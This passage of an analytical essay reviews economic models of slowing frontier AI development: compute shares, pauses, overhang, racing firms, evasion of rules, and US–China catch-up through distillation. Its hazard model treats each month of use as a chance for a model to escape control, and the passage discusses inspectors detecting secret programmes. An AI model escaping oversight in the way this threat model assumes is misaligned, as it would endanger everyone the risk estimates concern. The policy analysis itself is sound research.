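Gan's two 2026 preprints let readers check this argument and compare policies at a stated cost. They model one company that uses its compute to serve customers, advance capability or support safety research. The numbers come mostly from the AI Futures Project's judgments and Gan's own assumptions, so they show what those inputs imply and are not estimates of the actual risk.

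Capability F runs from 0, when AI fully automates coding, to 1, when it outperforms top experts. It advances at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε

K is the company's compute, and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F, and it rises tenfold over the scenario. The research elasticity ε is the percentage change in research speed when research compute changes by one per cent. These symbols are unrelated to the ε and φ in the earlier models. Gan sets ε to one half, so halving research compute reduces research speed to 71 per cent of its previous level.

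To find the arrival date, let compute grow as e^(Gt), divide both sides by φ(F) and integrate. The left side becomes a quantity that depends only on the capability reached. The right side is

x^ε(e^(γt) − 1)/γ, with γ = εG

Two companies that have reached the same capability have the same left side, so their right sides must be equal too. Let x₀ be the usual research share and T₀ the usual arrival date. A company with the share x then arrives at the date T for which

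(x/x₀)^ε(e^(γT) − 1) = e^(γT₀) − 1

Solving for T gives

T = (1/γ)·ln[1 + (x₀/x)^ε(e^(γT₀) − 1)]

The function φ no longer appears, so we don't need to know how much research speeds up as models improve if we know how long development takes at full speed.

In Gan's scenario, the full-speed time is 18 months and compute doubles every six months. With ε at one half, e^(γt) doubles every 12 months, so e^(γT₀) − 1 is 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83. Halving the research share multiplies this by 1.41. Adding 1 gives 3.59, which e^(γt) reaches after 22.1 months. The same formula gives the arrival date for a tenfold cut, which is roughly what AI Futures Project's minimum shares would mean for this company, since they leave 5 per cent of compute for capability research instead of the usual 50.

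| Research share | Month in which capability is halfway | Month of arrival at the endpoint | Months spent in the upper half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (full speed) | 15.1 | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| 25% | 18.8 | 22.1 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 29.2 | 33.1 | 4.0 |

This model supports AI Futures Project's complaint. The tenfold cut adds 15.1 months, but 14.1 of them come before capability reaches the halfway point. The upper half, which carries three quarters of the danger in this scenario, takes only one month longer than at full speed. Compute keeps growing during the slow early phase, so 5 per cent of the company's compute is a large amount by the time it reaches the dangerous levels.

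Limiting research to a fixed share of a growing compute stock therefore has a level effect, meaning it causes a delay but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. Dividing the research share by k causes a delay of at most (ln k)/G, the time compute takes to grow by a factor of k, however large the elasticity. The maximum delay is 6 months for a halving and 19.9 months for a tenfold cut.

This also helps reconcile Gan's result with the modified AI Futures Model, in which losing 90 per cent of research compute slows progress about sixfold. A sixfold slowdown corresponds to an elasticity of 0.78. Using that value instead of one half in Gan's formula moves the arrival date under the tenfold cut from 33.1 months to 35.9, only 2.8 months later. The results differ mainly because the earlier calculation froze compute. If compute stood still in Gan's model and full-speed development still took 18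 months, the tenfold cut would stretch it to 57 months with an elasticity of one half and to 108 months with 0.78. A good estimate of the research elasticity is therefore much more important for a policy that also stops compute growth than for one that lets compute grow.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Gan's hazard has two parts, both reduced by safety knowledge S:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]e^(−S)

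The term h(F) is the danger per month of using a model of capability F, because each month of use gives the model more chances to escape control. The term k(F) is the danger per step of progress, because training a stronger model is risky in itself. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) traces this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls the two kinds state risk and step risk. Asteroid strikes are a state risk, since the danger accumulates as long as people remain vulnerable. Creating the first superintelligence would be a step risk.

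If we ignore safety knowledge and sum the hazard over levels of capability instead of months, danger per month contributes h(F) times the time spent at each level, and danger per step contributes k(F) regardless of the company's speed. Going slower therefore increases the total hazard from danger per month and doesn't change the total from danger per step. Slowing down can make development safer only by giving safety knowledge more time to accumulate before the company reaches each level.

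The scenario divides the full-speed danger equally between the two kinds and sets the total at the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 per cent. To set how productive safety research is, Gan takes the group's judgment that a cap on risk could lower this total to 40 per cent, and assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would do the same. This modelling choice makes safety research quite productive. Danger also ends when development does, because Gan assumes that a top-expert AI still under control can help align whatever follows.

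### Who gives up the compute

Gan compares policies under a fixed service budget, so customers lose the same amount under each policy. In the main comparison, they lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months of average service. Extra safety compute can come directly from customers' services or from capability research, in which case customers get worse models later.

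Suppose customers supply all the extra compute for safety and research keeps its 50 per cent. A constant safety share can then rise from 5 to 14.8 per cent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 per cent. Changing the share over time lowers the probability to 51 per cent for the same cost. This rule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and gradually reduces the share, returning to 5 per cent when capability is halfway. Safety knowledge gained early protects almost all of development, and customers lose less when compute is taken from them early because the company has less of it and weaker models to run on it.

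No milestone arrives a day later under this policy. Judged by delay, it does nothing at all.

The next table shows how much also slowing research improves the best rules Gan found. The gain depends on how much of the research compute customers can use once development is finished. If they can use all of it, they lose a large improvement in service for every month of delay. If they can use none of it, they lose much less.

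| Service budget | Customers supply all the extra safety compute | Research may also slow, and customers can use all the freed compute | Research may also slow, and customers can use none of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

At the small budget, slowing research gains less than one percentage point. At larger budgets it gains much more, because customers have little compute left and each further unit of it is worth more to them. These rules are the best of the types Gan tested, but better ones may exist. If the probability at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75 per cent, the front-loaded rule lowers it to 14 per cent.

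Compute taken from research increases safety more per unit than compute taken from customers, because the resulting delay gives all knowledge longer to build up. The difference is about 25 per cent at the point where Gan compares them. The advantage reverses if the productivity of safety research is below about 16 per cent of its fitted value, because the extra exposure then outweighs the extra learning.

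The near-tie at the small budget also depends on the research share. If research uses more than 64 per cent of compute, a small cut causes little delay, and taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much customers can use. An elasticity below 0.31 has the same effect. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending did not go to serving paying customers. Some of that went to free users and internal work, so its research share could still be below 64 per cent, but on the face of it Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. With a research share of 65 per cent and no extra use for compute after development, allowing a slowdown gains 8.5 points instead of 0.9.

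Comparing policies on the same budget can still be unfair if the model is wrong about what happens after development finishes. In one version, Gan let customers fall back to 45 per cent of compute at that point, even though they could have used more. Under that assumption, the best rule cut research to 2 per cent of compute halfway through and gave customers 93 per cent. It delayed completion by 9.6 months and appeared to lower the probability of catastrophe to 38.6 per cent for the same budget. The rule had used nearly twice that budget before month 18, but it made up the difference because customers got more compute during the slowdown than they would have after development finished. Gan calls the gain spurious, and other analysts who measure cost in lost services could easily make the same mistake.

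### Learning first

A regulator may also want to guarantee a limit on the hazard in each month, not only on the total. In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan looks for rules that guarantee both that the combined hazard of three companies never exceeds 4.9 per cent a month and that no milestone arrives more than 12 months late. The deadline stands in for a rival who might catch up. The regulator has to choose the rule without knowing how productive safety research will be.

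In his solution, the company puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months, while capability stays constant. It then develops exactly as it would have at full speed, but a year later.

This takes only a small share of compute because compute keeps growing. Compute quadruples during the year of learning, so one eighth of it at the end of that year does the work that half would have done at the start. The two amounts keep growing at the same rate, so one eighth remains enough at every later stage. A company that starts τ months late needs only the share x₀e^(−Gτ). The other seven eighths can still be used for safety research during the 18 months of development.

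The limit is hardest to meet at the end, when the final model's danger per month is about 57 times the limit and the danger per step doubles that at full pace. Safety knowledge therefore has to cut the hazard by a factor of about 115. Twelve months of learning at the maximum rate and 18 months at nearly that rate are enough if research productivity is at least 0.69 times Gan's fitted value. The probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent at 0.69 times the fitted value and 2 per cent at the fitted value itself. Below 0.57 times, no rule can meet both requirements, and between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether one can.

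With constant compute, repeating the path would still take half of the company's compute. If nothing else changed, the lowest workable productivity would rise from 0.69 to about 0.78. Compute growth matters even more to customers, because without it they could get little compute back during the repeated path.

Under the version that leaves 8 per cent, they go without any service for 30 months, so they lose all of the first two years' services and 13 per cent of five years'. The 11.5 per cent budget in the previous comparison is a much smaller loss, because it covers only 18 months, when compute and capability are still low. Over five years it amounts to 0.37 per cent. The next table puts the policies on the same scale, all at the fitted productivity.

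| Policy | Largest delay | Five-year services lost | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 0 | 0% | 75% |
| Customers fund early safety research, small budget | 0 | 0.37% | 51% |
| Customers fund early safety research, largest budget | 0 | 2.2% | 30% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then repeat the normal path | 7.5 months | 4.1% | 8% |
| Learn for 12 months, with usual safety share afterwards | 12 months | 4.7% | 9% |
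| Learn for 12 months, with all spare compute in safety afterwards | 12 months | 13% | 2% |

It would be wrong to conclude from 51 and 8 per cent that learning first is simply the better method, because it costs at least 11 times as much. The table also contains a policy that no one should choose on these measures. Learning for 12 months and then returning to the usual safety share causes more delay, costs more and leaves more danger than learning for 7.5 months and keeping 40 per cent of compute in safety. (The costs of learning first assume that customers return to 45 per cent of compute after development. If they could have more, each month of delay would cost them more.)

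All of this assumes that what researchers learn from early models protects later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value as capability rises, learning first requires productivity above the fitted value to achieve both of its promised results.

### When delay raises danger

A short pause removes danger if

mA > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. Each unit of knowledge removes the same proportion of everything ahead, so learning is worth most while most of the danger is still to come. Meanwhile the cost of waiting rises with the capability of the model in use.

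In the running example, with the hazard assumed above, the two sides are equal when the index reaches 25. A pause of any length lowers the probability of catastrophe if it begins before that point and raises it if it begins after. Gan's scenario has a similar turning point. With the usual safety share and constant compute during the pause, an extra month at the start reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, but an extra month after month 15.9 increases it. If all compute serves customers during the pause, as in AI Futures Project's stopgap, safety learning runs at half its usual speed and the turning point comes at month 14.8.

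This seems to contradict AI Futures Project's view that late months are worth more. The disagreement is mostly about safety research. Gan's basic scenario assumes that a month of research adds as much knowledge with early models as with late ones, while the group expects advanced AI to help a great deal. When Gan assumes instead that research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of early knowledge loses its value, the best start for a 12-month pause moves from month 0 to month 9.2. Either change alone barely moves it. With both changes, the later start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for a start at month 0, so starting too early loses little of the benefit.

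The group also thinks that moving quickly is itself more dangerous late in development. In Gan's equation, danger per step is the same at any speed. If it rose with speed, slowing the final stretch would be worth more than he calculates.

If nobody learns anything from safety research, slower development only prolongs exposure to danger. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares that hold research at 7.7 per cent of compute then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a 21-month lag raises it by 16.8. The lag raises it more because most of the time it adds comes near the end. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because compute accumulates during the pause and the company then passes through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit also depends on speed not adding to the danger of each step. If it did, the pause would raise the probability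 instead.

Gan tests the main options under ten assumptions about safety research and the danger after development. Gan sets each rule to use about a year of delay, and full speed always carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe.

| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Minimum compute shares | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety research | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
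| Lag on models used for AI research | Between a 12-point rise and a 36-point fall |
| Cap on assessed risk | Between a 24-point rise and a 74-point fall |

The cap has both the best result and the worst. Its delay comes late in development, which helps if strong models make safety research more productive or if danger continues after development ends, and does harm otherwise. Compute rules fix the dates, so danger rises if safety research is less productive than expected. A cap keeps danger at the same level by changing the length of the delay. Gan's cap needs 25 months of delay instead of 12 if safety research is half as productive as expected, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that can spare only a year might abandon the cap. I wouldn't use this table as a final ranking, because the rules have equal delays but not equal costs.

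Economists have made a broader case that slowing down can backfire. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, people remain exposed to it until they develop protection or become rich enough to pay for more safety. The rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is then typically positive and may be high. In the 2024 version, they also point out that faster development means less time at each technology level, the same reasoning Gan applies to danger per month.

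*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises their argument about wealth, in which the hazard rises with a power of consumption and falls when society withholds more of its output for safety. For example, suppose the hazard is proportional to consumption and to the square of the share of output that isn't withheld. Doubling consumption then doubles the hazard, and withholding 29 per cent of output cancels the increase. A poor society may not think that worthwhile, but a rich one values extra consumption less and may withhold even more, so danger first rises with wealth and then falls. Faster growth can increase the danger per year and still reduce the total, because society reaches the safer period sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier model by Aschenbrenner in these terms.

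This is a good argument against slowing all technology equally, but a weaker one against compute governance, which tries to slow capability while safety research continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity that speeds up or slows down, whereas the company in Gan's model can move compute between capability and safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument applies to pacing to the extent that safety progress depends on capability progress, or that advanced AI would remove other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* stresses that an aligned superintelligence might prevent other existential catastrophes, in which case each year of delay adds a year of exposure to natural disasters and to dangers from other human technologies. Gan's probabilities don't include those dangers.

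### Pricing safety against growth

Gan reports danger and lost services separately and doesn't give a rate for converting one into the other. The economist Jones (2025) offers a way to convert them in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next 20 years, spending 5 per cent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most cases in his model, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

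For comparison, Jones estimates that the US gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

Under this valuation, Gan's results make the small service budget look very worthwhile. Even if full speed carries only a 5 per cent probability of catastrophe, the front-loaded rule lowers it by 2.4 percentage points. If the catastrophe kills everyone, that reduction is worth about $240,000 per person, and it requires giving up 2.1 months of one company's services. Loss of control might not kill everyone, though, and this way of valuing lives fails for large risks because nobody can pay several million dollars. The choice is harder among policies that give up more services, where lowering the probability of catastrophe by a few more percentage points can mean losing several per cent of five years' services.

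In a 2024 paper, Jones asks the reverse question of how much existential risk people should accept in return for very rapid growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In a simplified version, a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, a person would accept up to a 12 per cent chance of death to double their consumption for good, and up to 32 per cent for a tenfold rise. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that wellbeing approaches a ceiling, the limits might be 9 and 15 per cent, and no amount of growth would justify a risk above 17 per cent.

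These gambles compare AI now with no AI ever. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* allows for economic growth from sources other than AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. It also adds the option of pausing deployment to work on safety. In the simplified version, someone with 40 years to live who would accept a 12 per cent risk rather than never double their consumption would accept only about 0.3 per cent to avoid a one-year pause.

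## Adding rivals, evasion and restarts

A one-year pause may delay AI progress by much less than a year. Developers can recover some of the lost progress when the pause ends, and rivals not covered by the rule can keep working during it.

### When a pause ends

Suppose that progress in the running example halts for a year while compute keeps doubling every six months. Developers end the year with four times as much compute as they had at the start. If growth then resumes from the frozen level at its old rate, the danger level arrives 12 months late. If capability jumps straight to where it would have been without the pause, there is no delay at all. If developers recover half of the lost growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, the index doubles at the restart and the delay is six months. For a pause of length L after which developers recover a share ρ of the lost growth,

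delay = (1 − ρ)L

Whatever developers can recover quickly is the overhang: compute or ideas that accumulated during the restriction and allow faster progress when it ends.

The value of ρ depends on what the pause covers. In the version of the running example where compute and algorithms each supply half of growth, a pause might stop training and algorithmic research but let companies keep buying chips. Companies could then recover at most half of the lost growth after the pause, so ρ is at most one half. If researchers also keep improving algorithms, ρ could approach 1. If the pause freezes chip stocks as well as research, ρ is close to zero.

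The formula holds only if the pause ends before the danger level would have arrived. A one-year pause that starts when the index is at 50 ends six months after the original date. Even with full recovery, the danger level arrives six months late. But the index then jumps from 50 to 200 in one step, so people lose the six months that the last doubling before the danger level would normally have taken.

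A government can prevent such a jump by lifting the rule gradually. Suppose the overhang is complete, and after the pause the government lets the index double every three months. Capability then takes another year to return to its old path. If the government allows only the old growth rate, the full 12-month delay remains, however large the overhang is, but the restriction has to stay in force.

### How large an overhang to expect

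*Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets out two conditions for a dangerous overhang. First, the restriction has to end suddenly or companies have to evade it. Second, capability has to be able to catch up. A sudden end is easy to imagine, since a law can expire, a court can strike it down, or a new government can repeal it after a foreign breakthrough.

Full catch-up is less likely. Developers learn from each training run, so a very large run goes better if they did one a tenth of the size the year before. A pause also interrupts the feedback loop in which AI products bring in revenue, staff and data, and speed up research. AI Impacts thinks developers would catch up partly, but doesn't claim to know how much. Some policies, such as those that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas, also create little overhang.

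Maxime Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* makes the strongest claim that pauses backfire. In his model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of training investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, each of which has limited room to grow. Progress accelerates explosively once capability reaches a fixed level, for example when AI can automate more than 90 per cent of cognitive work. If software progress slows, developers reach the same level with more investment and better hardware, and with more software gains left to find. AI researchers can then find those gains quickly, because they don't have to wait for new factories.

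Larger computers make the acceleration faster still, because once training ends, a company can use the same machines to run copies of the trained system. Riché assumes that 100 times more investment allows ten times as many copies, which together do about three times as much research.

He simulated investment using up its fixed pool three times faster before the acceleration, which raised the maximum speed of progress from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year, or from 24 to 52 with the extra AI researchers included. He argues that a pause in software progress, which he did not simulate, would act in a similar way. He says that he chose some parameters arbitrarily and that the relative changes matter more than the absolute numbers. One reader objected that the pool of possible investment grows with spending on AI chips, so the model underestimates the benefits of spending early.

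A short pause has a much smaller effect in the running example than Riché's doubling, which comes from a much larger change that lasts for many years. If algorithmic research stops for a year while compute keeps doubling annually, the danger level arrives six months later, which gives six more months to prepare, and developers have 41 per cent more compute by then. Under Riché's assumptions, that compute makes AI research 9 per cent faster. The software gains still to come are also 2.5 per cent larger, if six orders of magnitude remained, the low end of Forethought's estimate. Together, these effects make progress at the danger level about 12 per cent faster.

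The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an intermediate result, in which the overhang appears as faster growth after the restart rather than as a jump. Gan finds that a company that pauses for 36 months at the start finishes in month 39.6 instead of month 18, a delay of 21.6 months. The same equations give a delay of only 5.2 months for a 12-month pause.

After the long pause, development takes 3.6 months instead of 18. But safety research continues during the pause, and if two rival countries both pause for 36 months, the probability of catastrophe falls from 80 to 2.3 per cent. This result again depends on Gan's assumptions that speed adds no danger to each step and that the danger ends with development.

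### When a rule reaches only part of the compute

Evasion can enter a growth model as a single parameter, the share of frontier compute that a rule reaches. Call it q. If one developer controls all the compute outside the rule and has equally good algorithms, its capability starts at 1 − q times the old level and grows at the old rate. It reaches the danger level after a delay of

ln(1/(1 − q))/g

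No rule can delay the danger level by more than this, however strict it is for those it reaches.

| Share of compute the rule reaches | Longest possible delay in the running example |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 6 months |
| 75% | 12 months |
| 90% | 19.9 months |
| 99% | 39.9 months |

Each halving of the share of compute that the rule doesn't reach adds one doubling time. A 30 per cent cut in growth gains the full 17.1 months only if the rule reaches at least 86 per cent of compute.

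It would be a mistake to multiply the strictness of a rule by its reach. A halt that reaches 90 per cent of compute does not cut growth by 90 per cent, which would delay the danger level by 30 years. The remaining tenth gets there in under two years more than it would have taken all the compute together. The date depends on the most capable system in the world, and the average is irrelevant to it. (If several developers share the unreached compute and don't cooperate, each starts lower and takes longer.)

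AI Impacts notes that a fixed limit on training runs becomes harder to monitor as the world's total compute grows.

### Racing companies

Rivals matter even when a government could regulate all of them, because competition determines how fast companies develop AI without a rule. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends his model to three companies. Each chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research, uses 5 per cent for safety and uses the rest to serve customers. The companies compete for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it has a head start. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

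Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, and r the monthly discount rate. If a common rule delays every company equally, no company's chance of winning changes, so the companies gain from waiting as long as V is larger than r.

A company that waits alone makes a different calculation. With N companies, it accounts for only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its month of delay reduces that hazard by V/N. It loses r through discounting, and it also loses some of its chance at the prize. This second loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Multiplying through by N, the company waits only if

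V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan uses three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, a κ of 7.5 per cent a month and a π of one half, which makes the right-hand side about 8.3 per cent a month. A racing company will therefore accept a month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much hazard as it would have to under a common rule.

| Case | Research share | Months to completion | Probability of catastrophe |
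| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four racing companies | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

As before, the 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs, and Gan chose κ so that racing companies would produce them. The model adds an estimate of how far the companies would slow down if they could agree, and an explanation of why they don't. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if the companies first had to account for all the hazard their own research adds, removing the contest afterwards would close only 39 per cent. Competition and shared danger reinforce each other, so neither alone explains why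 the companies race this fast.

Requiring safety research without limiting speed works less well in this model than it does for a single company. If every company has to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent. It would fall to about 46 per cent if the companies kept research at 50 per cent of compute, but safer development makes speed less risky for them, so they raise research to 75 per cent and leave no compute for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the probability is 4.1 per cent.

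Slowing down helps much more here than at Gan's small service budget, where it gained less than one percentage point. Here, customers' losses don't count and there is no deadline or foreign rival, so only discounting counts against delay. Waiting 51 more months reduces the present value of success by about 12 per cent but raises the chance of survival from 25 to 94 per cent. Limiting the delay to 12 months removes most of the advantage, because the best common rule then leaves a 47 per cent probability of catastrophe.

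If only one company slows to the common rule's pace, the probability of catastrophe falls by about a quarter as much as it would under the rule. It falls to 57 per cent, as the company's two rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent. Voluntary pledges have the same weakness, since any company could gain by breaking one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, does not include a pledge on speed. Gan therefore expects the accord's audits to affect risk only through safety work.

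The race would also slow to the coordinated pace if every company published its capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read the ones they published.

### A rival country

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan replaces the competing companies with a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader or copying it. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

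Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research and δ the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the rate a + δG. Solving for the time at which it reaches zero gives

catch-up time = (1/δ)·ln(1 + δG₀/a)

where G₀ is the gap when the leader stops. If the follower had no diffusion, it would need as long to catch up as its lag suggests. With diffusion, it needs longer, because part of its speed disappears as it approaches the leader.

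AI Futures Project judges that if the US halted with a lead of four to eight months, it would stay ahead for about 12 months. For a six-month lead to last 12 months in this simple version, 80 per cent of the follower's initial speed must come from diffusion. The follower then closes 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months of the halt and the rest in the next six. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion's share is 81 per cent. Gan assumed the 12-month figure and inferred the diffusion rate from it, and nobody has measured that rate directly.

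The follower catches up faster if both countries have already been paused for some time. Suppose both stop capability research, so that the gap stays the same, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. With Gan's square-root returns, the follower could do its own research four times as fast after two years. If it then secretly resumed, it would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.61 months.

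This matters for agreements because a country that cheats gains most if it gets ahead before the other responds. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and successful cheating 3.2. Inspectors who make m discoveries a month on average will miss a secret programme for the whole response window, w, with probability e^(−mw). Cheating is then worth 1 + 2.2e^(−mw) on average. To bring that down to the 2.5 from cooperation, mw has to be at least 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

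Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation, so it accepts monitoring only if it costs no more than that. At the cost Gan assumes, the agreement therefore needs a window of at least 6.9 months and stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement stays worthwhile until month 31.8. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months from the start, and an agreement is never worthwhile at the original cost. These dates depend on payoffs Gan made up for the example. The window shrinks only because compute grows, so an agreement that also froze chip stocks would keep it from shrinking.

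### Rules that make the leader safer and the world less safe

If only the leader slows down, the timing of the delay matters. Gan tests a monthly risk ceiling and a lag on the models companies may use for research. AI Futures Project proposed similar options. Without counting the follower, the ceiling lowers the leader's probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the lag lowers it to 68 per cent. When a racing follower is included, the results depend on when the danger ends.

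| Leader's policy | World risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | World risk if both countries run to completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 97% |
| Research held at 5% of compute, safety at 25% | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling and the lag slow the leader mainly near the end, which gives the follower time to build systems that are almost as powerful but less safe, because Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast. Catastrophes that start in the follower's country account for 13 percentage points of world risk at full speed, 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag. A pause at the start doesn't have this effect because it ends while the follower's systems are still relatively weak.

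This is a serious objection to choosing a rule by its domestic results alone, but it depends on the assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening to stop its rival's systems. If both countries run to completion, a race is so dangerous in this scenario that the ceiling and the lag can hardly make it worse. Even if both countries pause for 24 months, the probability of catastrophe is then 79 per cent, compared with 7 per cent if the first finisher ends the danger. Better safety research by the follower would help more. If the follower learns at the leader's usual rate, the risk with a 12-month pause by the leader falls from 94 to 62 per cent.

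### How much China relies on the US

A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk covers how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top US companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese competitors. Based on how capability has scaled with compute, that should give the US companies a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

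The growth model gives much the same lead. A 16-fold difference is a level effect of four doublings, or 12.8 months if effective compute doubles every 3.2 months, as Epoch AI's older estimates imply. The lead that remains after distillation also fits Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed US ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

ChinaTalk expresses dependence as a 6.5-month reduction in the gap, whereas Gan's model expresses it as 81 per cent of the follower's speed, but the two imply similar catch-up times. If the US stopped today, Chinese developers would reach its current level within about 13 months even if they could copy nothing. The models already released could help them get there sooner, but it would still take at least about 6.5 months unless they sped up. Gan's 12 months is near the top of this range.

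If US progress slowed by 30 per cent and Chinese progress did not slow, a 6.5-month US lead would last 22 months and a 13-month lead would last 43. In the running example, the US would take 57 months to reach the danger level after a 30 per cent cut, so China would get there first in either case. The slowdown would therefore delay the world's arrival by at most 13 months, rather than the 17.1 months by which it would delay the US.

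ChinaTalk considers two kinds of US policy. Limits on companies' compute or methods would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so if US companies gave up half of theirs, they would lose only about three months by the calculation above. Holding finished models back for safety tests might not shrink the lead at all, because a six-month hold would also deprive Chinese companies of six months of new models to learn from. But it does not slow capability growth inside US companies, and does little about dangers from models they use internally.

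Estimates of how much distillation matters vary. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, estimates that the gap could almost double without it, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mainly prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the largest gains. Chinese experts could supply similar data at a higher cost. If that is right, cutting off distillation would slow China less than the 6.5-month figure suggests, and a slower US frontier would also hold China back less. But reinforcement learning needs a lot of compute, which Chinese companies are short of.

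According to ChinaTalk, distillation alone understates China's dependence on the US, because Chinese companies also benefit from US research ideas, cheaper second-hand training data and stolen secrets. But ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming told his AI division not to distil other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, reportedly because this could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake. In Gan's model, copying also helps a follower catch up but not overtake, because the diffusion term falls to zero when the follower draws level.

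US companies are trying to make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that the defences hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes or the actions it takes on a customer's machine, so Chinese companies can test that code and train on what works. In Gan's model, halving diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader uses the extra time to pause longer, world risk falls from 29 to 18 per cent.

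### The case for keeping the lead

Opponents of pacing argue that restraint would let China take the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, put the US lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". If the first country to build very powerful AI gains lasting control over its rivals, losing even a little of the lead could matter more than the safety research that slowing down allows.

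The lead has also been shrinking on some measures. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download) were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But more recently, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter chip rules and defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

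Sacks's argument is strongest against a long halt by the US alone. In Gan's model, a year's pause uses up the entire lead, and even a slowdown that preserves the lead leaves the US less time to respond to a later Chinese advance. The argument is weaker against short or moderate slowdowns, because it assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on US progress. If a US halt would take 13 months to erase a visible lead of 6.5 months, each month of the halt shortens the lead by half a month on average.

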